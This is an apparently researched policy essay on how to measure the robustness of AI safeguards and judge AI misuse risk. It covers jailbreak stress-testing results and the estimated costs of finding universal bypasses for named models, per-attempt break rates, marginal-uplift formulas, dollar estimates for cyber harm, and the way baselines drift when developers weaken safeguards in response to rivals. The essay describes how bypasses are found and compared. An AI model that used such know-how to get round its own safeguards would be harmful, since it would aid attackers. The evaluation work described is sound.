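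Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks* (2026), named after the usual severity score for software flaws, takes Vassilev's proof as confirmation that bypasses are permanent. Even if they are, they need not be common, easy to find or harmful. Vassilev stresses that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find bypasses, and that developers can keep finding new adversarial prompts and updating their guardrails against them. His goal is for finding a new bypass to take more resources than attackers have. A developer can meet that fixed limit without a perfect safeguard.

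A supporter of the strict versions can also accept the objection and say that nobody should release a model capable of grave harm. That is probably right for a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. But if regulators applied the no-output rule to everything on a list like Anthropic's, including log tampering, they would have to ban every leading model.

### What it costs to break a safeguard

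If every model fails eventually, knowing how hard each one is to break is more useful than knowing whether it can be broken. FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison measures this difficulty without using other tools as a baseline. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for bypasses, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced tester had put together.

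The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testers first tried each combination on eight requests per field, then on 24 more, and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in a field, and counted a bypass as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

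| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

An attacker who picked combinations at random would need about 16 tries to find a universal bypass of Grok and about 56 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost for Grok at only $24 for cyberattacks alone. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because 1,000 random tries could all fail even if one combination in every few hundred worked.

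The comparison is much better at exposing weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones. Timm and colleagues left out attack methods that adapt to the model's answers, which are expensive but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. Failing to find a universal bypass doesn't rule one out, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The prices are based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more reliable for ranking the models than for predicting what an actual attacker would pay. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successes that human graders found.

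The price also doesn't show how much harm a bypass could do, because Timm and colleagues did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or would have helped an attacker. And $14,000 is not a lot of money to a ransomware gang that expects to make millions.

FAR.AI worries about the gap between models largely because attackers have alternatives. An attacker blocked by Fable 5's safeguards can try Grok, so improving those safeguards may achieve little until Grok's improve. This is close to a marginal argument. FAR.AI proposes a minimal standard that requires every model to withstand common attacks that other developers already know how to stop. This standard also compares a developer with its rivals, but the comparison can only make the standard stricter, so a developer can't cite a rival's bad safeguards to excuse its own.

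### The chance of a break per attempt

Gray Swan reports how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Its misuse benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons each cover 54 models. Attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

Even these low success rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 2.9%, an attacker has a better than even chance after 24 attempts, and at 6.2% after 11. A developer that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests could therefore greatly reduce an attacker's overall chance of success, which the per-attempt figure doesn't show.

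Real attempts aren't independent, though. In the November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had that same chance, a person who sent 100 would have about a 6% chance of never producing a break. Nearly three-quarters of the entrants never produced one. Many may have given up early, but the successes were probably also concentrated among skilled people, so the average is a poor guide to what the best of them can do.

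Both measures also give a good score to a model that refuses everything. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers publish the rate at which they block harmless requests alongside the robustness figures. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

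### Arguing that the model can't do it

Safeguards matter less if the model can't do the dangerous thing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability safety case argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking capabilities.

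To make such a case, a developer could list the ways a model might contribute to a serious cyberattack and, for each one, choose tasks the model would have to be able to do. Testers would then turn off the safeguards, give the model good tools and expert help, and have it attempt the tasks. If it clearly failed all of them, bypassing the safeguards wouldn't give an attacker access to any seriously dangerous capability. The model might still break the no-output rule, for example by writing ransomware that doesn't work, but it would satisfy the no-serious-misuse rule. The developer wouldn't need to know what other tools attackers have.

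Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability consists of failed tests, but a model can also fail because the testers handled it badly. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies' thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, so companies may underestimate the risk by testing without enough expert involvement. Results can also become outdated, because better tools or further training may give the model abilities it lacked when it was tested.

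The most capable models are already too good at hacking for an inability case. Anthropic couldn't have made one for Mythos, for example. The approach still works for smaller models, and for particular tasks that even a leading model can't do, as long as someone repeats the tests on each new version.

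## The marginal-uplift standard and how to calculate it

A model that is too capable for an inability case may still meet the marginal-uplift standard. Marginal uplift is the expected harm when attackers have access to the model minus the expected harm when they don't.

### The calculation

Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average damage per success. Access to a model can change all three for people who were attacking anyway. It can also attract newcomers who would not otherwise have tried. The formula therefore has a part for each group:

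marginal harm = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *D*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *D*₀) + *N*ₙ × *P*ₙ × *D*ₙ

*N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the success rate and *D* is the damage per success. The subscript 0 refers to existing attackers without the model, 1 to the same attackers with it, and n to newcomers, who do no harm without it.

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt one attack a year. A model makes them slightly better at it and draws in 200 beginners.

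| Group | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers without the model | 1,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Existing attackers with the model | 1,000 | 12% | $1 million | $120 million |
| Newcomers with the model | 200 | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |

Total harm with access is $130 million, and marginal harm is $30 million. Existing attackers who have improved cause $20 million of the marginal harm, and newcomers cause the other $10 million.

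A regulator who applied the absolute standard as a fixed limit on expected harm would count the full $130 million, since all 1,200 attackers now use the model and their alternatives are irrelevant. Under the marginal standard, only the $30 million counts. With a limit of $50 million, the model would fail the absolute test and pass the marginal one. Under the no-output rule, the model fails if it gives even one prohibited answer, regardless of these figures.

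The same difference affects how people read crime reports. Investigators would find traces of the model in all 130 successful attacks, but about 100 attacks would have succeeded without it.

Success rates can mislead too. The average success rate across all 1,200 attackers rises only from 10% to 10.8%, because the beginners succeed less often. If 1,000 beginners had joined instead of 200, the average would have fallen to 8.5% while total harm rose to $170 million.

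Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They think marginal risk is usually better suited to dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, than to dangers that AI creates, such as AI systems escaping human control. If a danger can't exist without AI, the harm without AI is zero, so marginal harm equals total harm.

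### Skill, speed, scale and cost

A model can increase attackers' skill, speed or scale, and each affects the formula differently. More skill raises the success rate, enables people who could not otherwise have managed an attack, and may let established criminals go after richer victims. More speed lets each person make more attempts. Someone who needs two weeks for an attack instead of a month can make about twice as many in a year. Greater scale also increases the number of attempts, because one person can run many at once, such as sending personalised scam emails to 10,000 people rather than 50.

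Lowering the cost of an attack gives attackers more incentive to try it. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of earning a $400,000 ransom. The attacker loses $10,000 on average, so it isn't worth trying. If a model cuts the cost to $20,000, the same attack earns $20,000 on average. There will probably be more attacks, even though nobody has become better at hacking.

These gains multiply. If the model in the example also let each existing attacker make two attempts a year, their expected harm would be $240 million. The extra speed alone would add $100 million and the extra skill alone $20 million, but together they add $140 million. Someone who tested only whether the model raised the success rate would miss most of that increase.

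### Where the test came from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for the marginal test in AI policy. It appeared in February 2024, when the argument was mainly about whether developers should publish their models' weights. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations with an interest in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues adapted a computer security method for listing threats and defences into a six-step framework, which they tried out on automated searches for software vulnerabilities.

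1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here the attackers ranged from lone hackers to states.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security. They also needed to find only one usable flaw, while defenders had to deal with all of them.
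3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders could run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw didn't expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The team knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability searches with an open model. Closed models weren't an obvious improvement. ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the same recent flaw when shown the code, and a developer who monitored such requests would struggle to tell attackers from defenders.
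5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Researchers had already used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk here. They applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people and reached the opposite conclusion. Users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, the resulting images were already causing harm, and good defences were hard to find. So under this framework, the existence of older tools is not enough to clear a model.

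They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The cybersecurity study, by Seger and colleagues (2023), did not report how common malware attacks already were, and did not compare open models with web searches or closed models. They concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse.

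Missing evidence of marginal risk is not evidence that the risk is low, although people who favour open models sometimes take reassurance from that finding. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. Their verdict on vulnerability searches also applied to the models of early 2024. Two years later, Mythos could find previously unknown flaws, so someone would have to redo the analysis, starting with the assumptions in the last step.

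The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly produced *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It still recommends the marginal test, but reports that most evaluations don't yet systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Putting numbers on attackers

The six steps don't produce a number. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to produce one for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They estimated how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes per year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage results, first assuming attackers have no useful AI, then assuming they do.

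Volume uplift is the growth in the number of attempts, and efficacy uplift is the growth in the success rate. In the example with 1,000 criminals, attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,200, so volume uplift is 1.2. The success rate rises from 10% to 10.8%, so efficacy uplift is about 1.08. Their product is 1.3, which is the 30% increase in harm. A third kind, target uplift, means reaching larger and better-defended victims, and has no simple formula.

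Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the risk of ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model simulate five different experts. The results suggest that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and that no single factor drove the increase in all seven. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. This caution is justified because, in the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

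The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. That is plausible for success rates, because researchers can give a model to one group of volunteers and not to another, but such a trial cannot show how many people would take up cybercrime because a model had made it easier.

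### A dollar estimate for Mythos

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed published attempt to calculate marginal harm for a current model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues wanted a common measure for comparing companies' capability thresholds. They divided attackers into five tiers by sophistication, from AT1 (low-skill, high-volume) to AT5 (comparable to a nation-state), and estimated how much more harm each tier would do if the public had access to Mythos Preview, the April version of Mythos.

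| Tier | Attacks included | Yearly harm without AI | Added by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| AT2 | Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| AT4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
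| AT5 | Attacks on infrastructure or a whole nation | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

For ransomware at large companies, for example, Anterola and colleagues start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that the model would lead to 10% more, or 5,000. They assume that 60% of these succeed and that each success does $4 million of damage, which gives $12 billion in added damage a year. The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten tries.

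That success rate is generous for real attacks. Anterola and colleagues also estimated it by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of such an attack, and got 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They note the discrepancy but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% for the AT3 tier would cut that tier's figure from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Nearly three-quarters of the total doesn't depend on that test. It comes from the two lowest tiers, where the extra attempts and success rates are the team's own assumptions. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, and GPT-5.5, which completed it in two of ten tries, would add $55.9 billion. Mythos Preview adds only $12 billion when measured against GPT-5.5 rather than a world without AI.

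In one respect, the $67.9 billion is too low, because it covers only the additional attempts and leaves out any improvement in the attacks that would have happened anyway. In the example with 1,000 criminals, the same method would count the newcomers' $10 million and leave out the existing attackers' $20 million. If existing attackers in the three lowest tiers achieved the same success rates that Anterola and colleagues assume for the additional attempts, the same inputs would add another $96.5 billion.

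The $500 billion baseline is an external estimate of global cybercrime damage, and its 90% confidence interval spans a factor of ten, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs for each kind of attack to add up to $500 billion. All the dollar figures scale with that baseline, so the added harm could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion even if the other assumptions are correct.

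The estimate also depends on who gets access. With the central baseline, it doubles to $135.8 billion if the weights are public, falls to $39.3 billion if the developer filters requests, and falls to $0.32 billion if only vetted users have access. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the multipliers behind these figures are guesses. The multipliers also leave out any protection that defenders could get from the same model.

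Their only firm claim about the dollar figures is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They take the $1 billion figure from a California AI law, SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident rather than a yearly total. The claim is fairly safe, because even with the lowest baseline it would hold if their guesses about additional attempts were 13 times too high. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, so almost any model useful to scammers would add more harm than that. A limit on marginal harm set at that level would rule out many ordinary models along with Mythos.

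### Why judge by the difference?

Supporters of the marginal standard assume that people should judge a decision by the difference it makes. Blocking an answer protects nobody if it leaves attackers as well equipped as before.

*Marginal risk is BS* attacks this premise with its example of a careless virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The example doesn't work very well, because the laboratory would fail a marginal test too. If there were ten such laboratories with independent risks, the monthly chance of a pandemic would be about 9.6%. Closing one would lower it to about 8.6%, so each laboratory adds nearly its full one percentage point even when there are nine others.

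A comment under the post suggests a harder case, with three developers that each carry an independent 80% risk. If the risk is of a single catastrophe, its overall chance is 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would still be 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points and could defend its project as a small addition to an existing danger. Misuse can work the same way. If three models would each give an attacker all the help needed, withdrawing just one would not hinder the attacker, so each developer can truthfully say that its model makes no difference.

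This is a serious problem when developers apply the test to themselves one at a time. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. A government that can restrict all three models avoids this problem because it can calculate the total harm they add. But it can't do much about weights people have already downloaded, or about a developer in another country.

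Another premise is that restrictions have costs, so they need to prevent enough harm to be worth it. Suppose that blocking the model in the example would cost legitimate users $50 million a year. The block would prevent only $30 million of harm, so it would do more harm than good, even though the total harm is $130 million. If the marginal harm were zero, a block that cost users anything would not be worth it.

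But the formula for marginal harm leaves out those costs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risk, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A model that adds $30 million of harm might be well worth releasing if it saves hospitals $1 billion, but not if it does nothing useful. This premise is therefore an argument for weighing harm against benefits, which the formula for marginal harm doesn't do.

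The argument's remaining premise is that a standard with no comparison would also rule out search engines. Kapoor and colleagues observe that open models can give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but that the same information is on the internet. If a model is unacceptable because it can provide these facts, it is hard to see why a search engine or a university library is acceptable.

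This is a good argument against the no-output rule, but a weak one against the milder absolute standard, since a regulator can set a fixed limit high enough to allow search engines. It also doesn't show that any particular model is as harmless as a search engine. A search engine can lead someone to a page about a technique, but a model can explain why that person's attempt failed and suggest what to change. Because two tools containing the same facts can differ greatly in how much they help a beginner, researchers run controlled trials instead of just checking whether the information is online.

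## Choosing the baseline, and what happens when it moves

Testers can compare a model with a search engine, a hacking toolkit, last year's model or a rival's, and whether the model passes often depends on the choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that AI developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

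### What to compare a model with

Suppose testers ask people with moderate computer skills to break into a practice network. With a new model and a bypass that anyone can copy, 30% of attempts succeed. A regulator prohibits any model from adding more than 3 percentage points to attackers' success rate. The table applies that rule with seven baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Points added | Verdict |
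|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4% | 26 | Fails |
| Standard security tools | 10% | 20 | Fails |
| What attackers actually use | 12% | 18 | Fails |
| Rivals' models with working safeguards | 15% | 15 | Fails |
| Best open-weight model | 24% | 6 | Fails |
| Developer's previous model | 28% | 2 | Passes |
| Rivals' models after a bypass | 29% | 1 | Passes |

Web search is a natural baseline for beginners. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses search engines, public documents and ordinary software. It defines uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. If people can't do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. But someone who can't do a task with a search engine may be able to do it with a free security scanner, so the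 same model could have infinite uplift against one baseline and almost none against the other. Experienced hackers already have such scanners, so standard security tools are a better baseline for them.

The developer's previous model is a convenient baseline because the developer already has the test results, but it is a fair one only if attackers can still use it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. If the developer has withdrawn the previous model, the new one may add far more than 2 points.

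Rivals' models give two very different baselines, depending on whether their safeguards are working or bypassed, and the bypassed baseline is more lenient. In June Anthropic reported that other models could find Amazon's flaws without any bypass, so it didn't need the more lenient baseline for those flaws. The choice of baseline would matter for a harder task that rivals' safeguards normally block. Testers also have to bypass the safeguards on both models or neither, because bypassing only the rival's will make the new model look safer than it is.

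Published estimates vary just as much with the baseline. Anterola and colleagues' estimate for Mythos Preview is more than four-fifths smaller when the baseline is GPT-5.5 rather than a world without AI.

### Tools that attackers can't use

A tool belongs in the baseline only if attackers who were refused the new model would use it instead. Some attackers won't have heard of the tool, can't pay for it, or can't get it to work.

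Suppose that 40% of attackers know that a rival's model can be useful once bypassed. Half of those can afford to find a bypass, and half of that group also has the skill. So 10% of attackers use the bypassed model and succeed 29% of the time, while the other 90% use standard tools and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is about 12%, which is the table's figure for what attackers actually use. A tester who assumed that everyone had the bypassed model would estimate the uplift at 1 percentage point instead of 18.

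The same reasoning applies to the new model. The 30% depends on a bypass that anyone can copy. If that bypass were as hard to obtain as the rival's, and only the same 10% of attackers could use it, nearly all of the 18 points would disappear.

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold before a company can say that weakening its safeguards to a rival's level adds no misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. They consider the first two conditions questionable, because a famous model may attract people who would never have found an obscure one, and moving from a commercial service to a model that users have to run themselves can take real effort. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. One might be better at reading code and another at planning,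 so an attacker could do more with both than with either alone.

Attackers' current habits aren't a perfect baseline either. A ransomware gang may ignore a tool today because it has something easier, then learn to use the tool within a week of losing the easier option, while a bored teenager might give up. So the baseline has to be a prediction of what each kind of attacker would do after losing that option, and a survey of what they use now is only a starting point.

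### Ten small steps

In the table, attackers using the developer's previous model already succeeded 28% of the time. Suppose their success rate was 10% with only standard security tools, and the developer then released ten models that each added 2 percentage points. If the regulator applied the 3-point limit by comparing each release with the one before, all ten would pass. The success rate would reach 28% after the ninth release and 30% after the tenth, three times where it started.

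If the regulator had kept the original 10% as the baseline, the first release would have passed with 2 points and the second would have failed with 4.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this kind of unnoticed rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. Expressing the limit as a percentage of the baseline makes the problem worse. Going from 10% to 12% is an increase of a fifth, but going from 28% to 30% is an increase of only a fourteenth, so equal steps look smaller as the baseline rises. If the rule allowed each release to raise the success rate by a fifth, the increases would compound, and ten releases could take it from 10% to about 62%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that this kind of exponential growth could occur if developers use existing models as the baseline.

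Small steps are also hard to measure. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 12%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need about 60 in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. A regulator who checks only the steps could therefore miss every one, even though a small trial would reveal the total increase.

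*Marginal risk is BS* observes that a developer can exploit a moving baseline by advancing at the same pace in smaller steps. Three releases that each add 2 points would pass the test, even though a single release that added 6 would fail. The post adds that having more developers multiplies the problem, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month add 10% between them. The increases do add up this way if the companies keep overtaking one another and each compares its model with the current leader. But if all ten release nearly identical models on the same day, attackers gain little from having ten to choose from.

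Sometimes other companies move the baseline. Tse and colleagues want open-weight models to get the most intensive evaluation if they exceed the best closed models, standard tests if they match them, and lighter checks if they are well below them. This directs effort to the models that add the most. But a developer could hold a model back for a year while the closed models improved, then release it with only light checks, even though attackers could do as much with it as before.

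The marginal standard is still accurate about the effect of blocking a single release. Blocking the tenth would lower attackers' success rate from 30% to 28%, so it is misleading to tell the public that it would prevent the whole 20-point rise. But it is a mistake to judge the ten releases separately when the important decision is whether to allow all ten.

### When each developer cites the others

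Rivals' models can also move the baseline. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, all with working safeguards, and attackers succeed 15% of the time. One developer removes its safeguards, and the rate rises to 29%. That 14-point increase badly fails the 3-point test. But the other two developers can now remove their own safeguards and pass the test, because doing so adds almost nothing to the rate.

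Then the first developer to weaken its safeguards can point to the other two as a reason not to restore them. All three pass the test from then on, even though requiring all of them to restore their safeguards would bring the rate back down to 15%. Williams and colleagues describe this as letting the least responsible actor set the industry's baseline. Several companies' safety policies already allow adjustments when a rival has weaker safeguards.

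The race can start even if nobody has removed any safeguards. A company might overestimate a rival's model because the rival exaggerated the model's abilities in a press release, or it might not know about safeguards the rival keeps secret. Either mistake gives the company a reason to weaken its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections.

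Safeguards cost money and annoy users, so it is understandable that a company would want to drop them when its rivals do. Keeping them may lose it customers without protecting anyone, though it may also win some, since businesses often pay more for a supplier they trust. But nobody would expect an airline to persuade a regulator that it could cut maintenance because a competitor had more crashes, and Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison.

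Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. A railway therefore can't meet the standard by pointing to a less safe railway. This comparison sets a minimum that can rise as technology improves, whereas AI companies that cite careless rivals use comparison to justify doing less.

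### "Others would provide it anyway"

Philosophers were debating this excuse long before AI. In Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that the research shouldn't happen but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

Glover begins with the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They later feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody would notice that fraction. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

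Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a grimmer version (retold in the New Statesman). A thousand torturers used to have one victim each, and each turned his victim's dial 1,000 notches, leaving the victim in agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns all thousand victims' dials by one notch. No victim can feel a single notch, so each torturer can claim to hurt nobody, but once all the torturers have pressed their buttons, every victim is in as much pain as before. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raises the same question about the many people who may have suffered slight, undetectable harm from the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak.

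The ten releases resemble the bandits' second raid, but they are easier to judge. Some philosophers, including Kagan (2011) in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubt that a pain can get worse without the victim noticing. A 2-point increase doesn't raise this difficulty, because it means 20 more successful attacks in every 1,000, and the victims will notice those. The increase looks negligible only next to the hundreds of other attacks. Glover describes a similar illusion in people who think that saving one life is pointless because a famine will kill thousands more.

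Kagan has another reply, for cases in which most acts do nothing and one unknown act triggers all the harm. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Only one in 25 purchases triggers an order, so each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is the same as if every purchase led to one more chicken suffering. AI releases can work this way too. If one of ten releases will let a gang shut down a hospital at a cost of $500 million, and nobody knows which, each release has an expected harm of $50 million.

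These replies work against the excuse that a contribution is too small. They are less effective against the chemist's excuse that the harm would be the same without him. If a developer knows that two rivals already offer everything an attacker needs, there is no unknown trigger point left for its own model to reach.

Dividing responsibility for the harm among developers instead would face Kagan's objection that shares have little to do with what an act changes. Suppose four people are enough to save 25 lives, and a fifth joins them. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth could justify joining them rather than saving a different person who will otherwise die. Similarly, a developer that counted a third of the harm as its own could spend large sums on safeguards that protected nobody, when the money could have gone into repairing software.

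Parfit tried to answer this in 1984 by arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. He retracted this in *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends a version of his 1984 view, so philosophers haven't settled the matter.

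Glover's answer is to look at side effects. The chemist could have done useful research instead. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, while taking the job makes it a little more respectable. Small influences can build on each other, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals, and the race between developers is one. A developer that weakens its safeguards gives its rivals an excuse to do the same, so it is wrong to treat their behavior as fixed when calculating the difference the developer makes.

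Glover admits that side effects don't always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good by taking the post. He also discusses a principle he takes from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me. He objects that following this principle may harm other people. The same criticism applies to a developer that blocks hospitals from using its model to find their own vulnerabilities when attackers can find them with another model.

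The law is sometimes stricter. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that he would have become ill without that mine, but courts in some places would hold all five liable. The philosopher Katz similarly argues that consumers can contribute causally to a harm that would have happened without their purchase. Katz recognises that the contribution may be tiny, which leaves open how much it should count. These arguments are a good reason to make a developer pay compensation if an attacker used its model, but they don't show that withdrawing the model would have saved the victim.

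So "others would provide it anyway" is sometimes a sound argument about one developer's decision, but not when the others are responding to that decision.

### Repairing the baseline

The simplest solution is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the example of 2023-level technology, and the Frontier Model Forum describes static historical standards as one of developers' two approaches. With a fixed baseline, small increases in risk still add up. But as attackers get better tools, the comparison becomes a worse measure of what blocking access would achieve. Under a baseline from November 2021, help with finding Log4Shell would always count as severe, although every scanner now detects it. Eventually every useful model would fail, including those that gave attackers nothing new.

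An old baseline is also hard to reconstruct. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models mainly from historical rates and past incidents, with experts checking the results. This will get harder because criminals now use AI. Recent crime figures already include some of its effects, and older figures miss later changes in crime unrelated to AI.

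Another repair is to keep comparing each model with the previous release but also limit the total increase. With a limit of 6 points, the first three 2-point releases would pass and the fourth would fail. The regulator would need to apply one limit to the whole industry, since ten companies with 6 points each could otherwise add 60. Whoever released first would use up the allowance, which would favour established companies. Errors would also add up, so if every test understated the increase by half a point, the recorded total would be 5 points too low after ten tests.

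*Marginal risk is BS* mentions a variant that limits how fast risk may increase. This would stop developers from passing just by taking smaller steps, but risk could still keep rising. An increase of 6 percentage points a year would take attackers' success rate from 10% to 40% in five years.

A regulator could also count only lawful or properly safeguarded alternatives. In the table, the baseline would then drop from 29%, for bypassed rivals, to 15%, for rivals whose safeguards work, and the new model would fail by a wide margin. A careless developer could no longer lower the standard for everyone else. But criminals don't limit themselves to lawful alternatives. For attackers who can already bypass a rival's model, blocking the new one would lower their success rate by only 1 percentage point, while legitimate users would lose it entirely. The regulator would also have to decide which safeguards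 are good enough to count, which requires a fixed standard for the rivals. Anterola and colleagues propose something close to that, a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, which companies could choose to exceed. They acknowledge that enforcing it would take an oversight body with the power to audit.

The remaining repair is to add an absolute ceiling to the marginal test. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* advises companies or regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before comparing models. Suppose a release may add at most 3 points and may not take attackers above 20% in total. The first five 2-point releases would pass, and the sixth would fail because it would take them to 22%. A single release that added more than 3 points would still fail the marginal test.

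This seems the best of the four for a regulator with authority over the whole industry, since it keeps the useful part of the marginal test. It is also the most demanding, because the regulator or someone else must decide how many successful attacks are tolerable and then measure the total. Progress needn't end once the total reaches 20%. If software makers repaired enough flaws to bring attackers' success down to 14%, three more releases could each add 2 points.

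A ceiling is much less useful to a single company, or to a country whose attackers can use foreign models. If weights published abroad have already taken attackers past the ceiling to 25%, refusing a domestic model that would take them to 26% prevents only a further 1-point increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable, because once it is, a decision about one more model may come too late to bring it down.

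## Scoring the severity of a bypass

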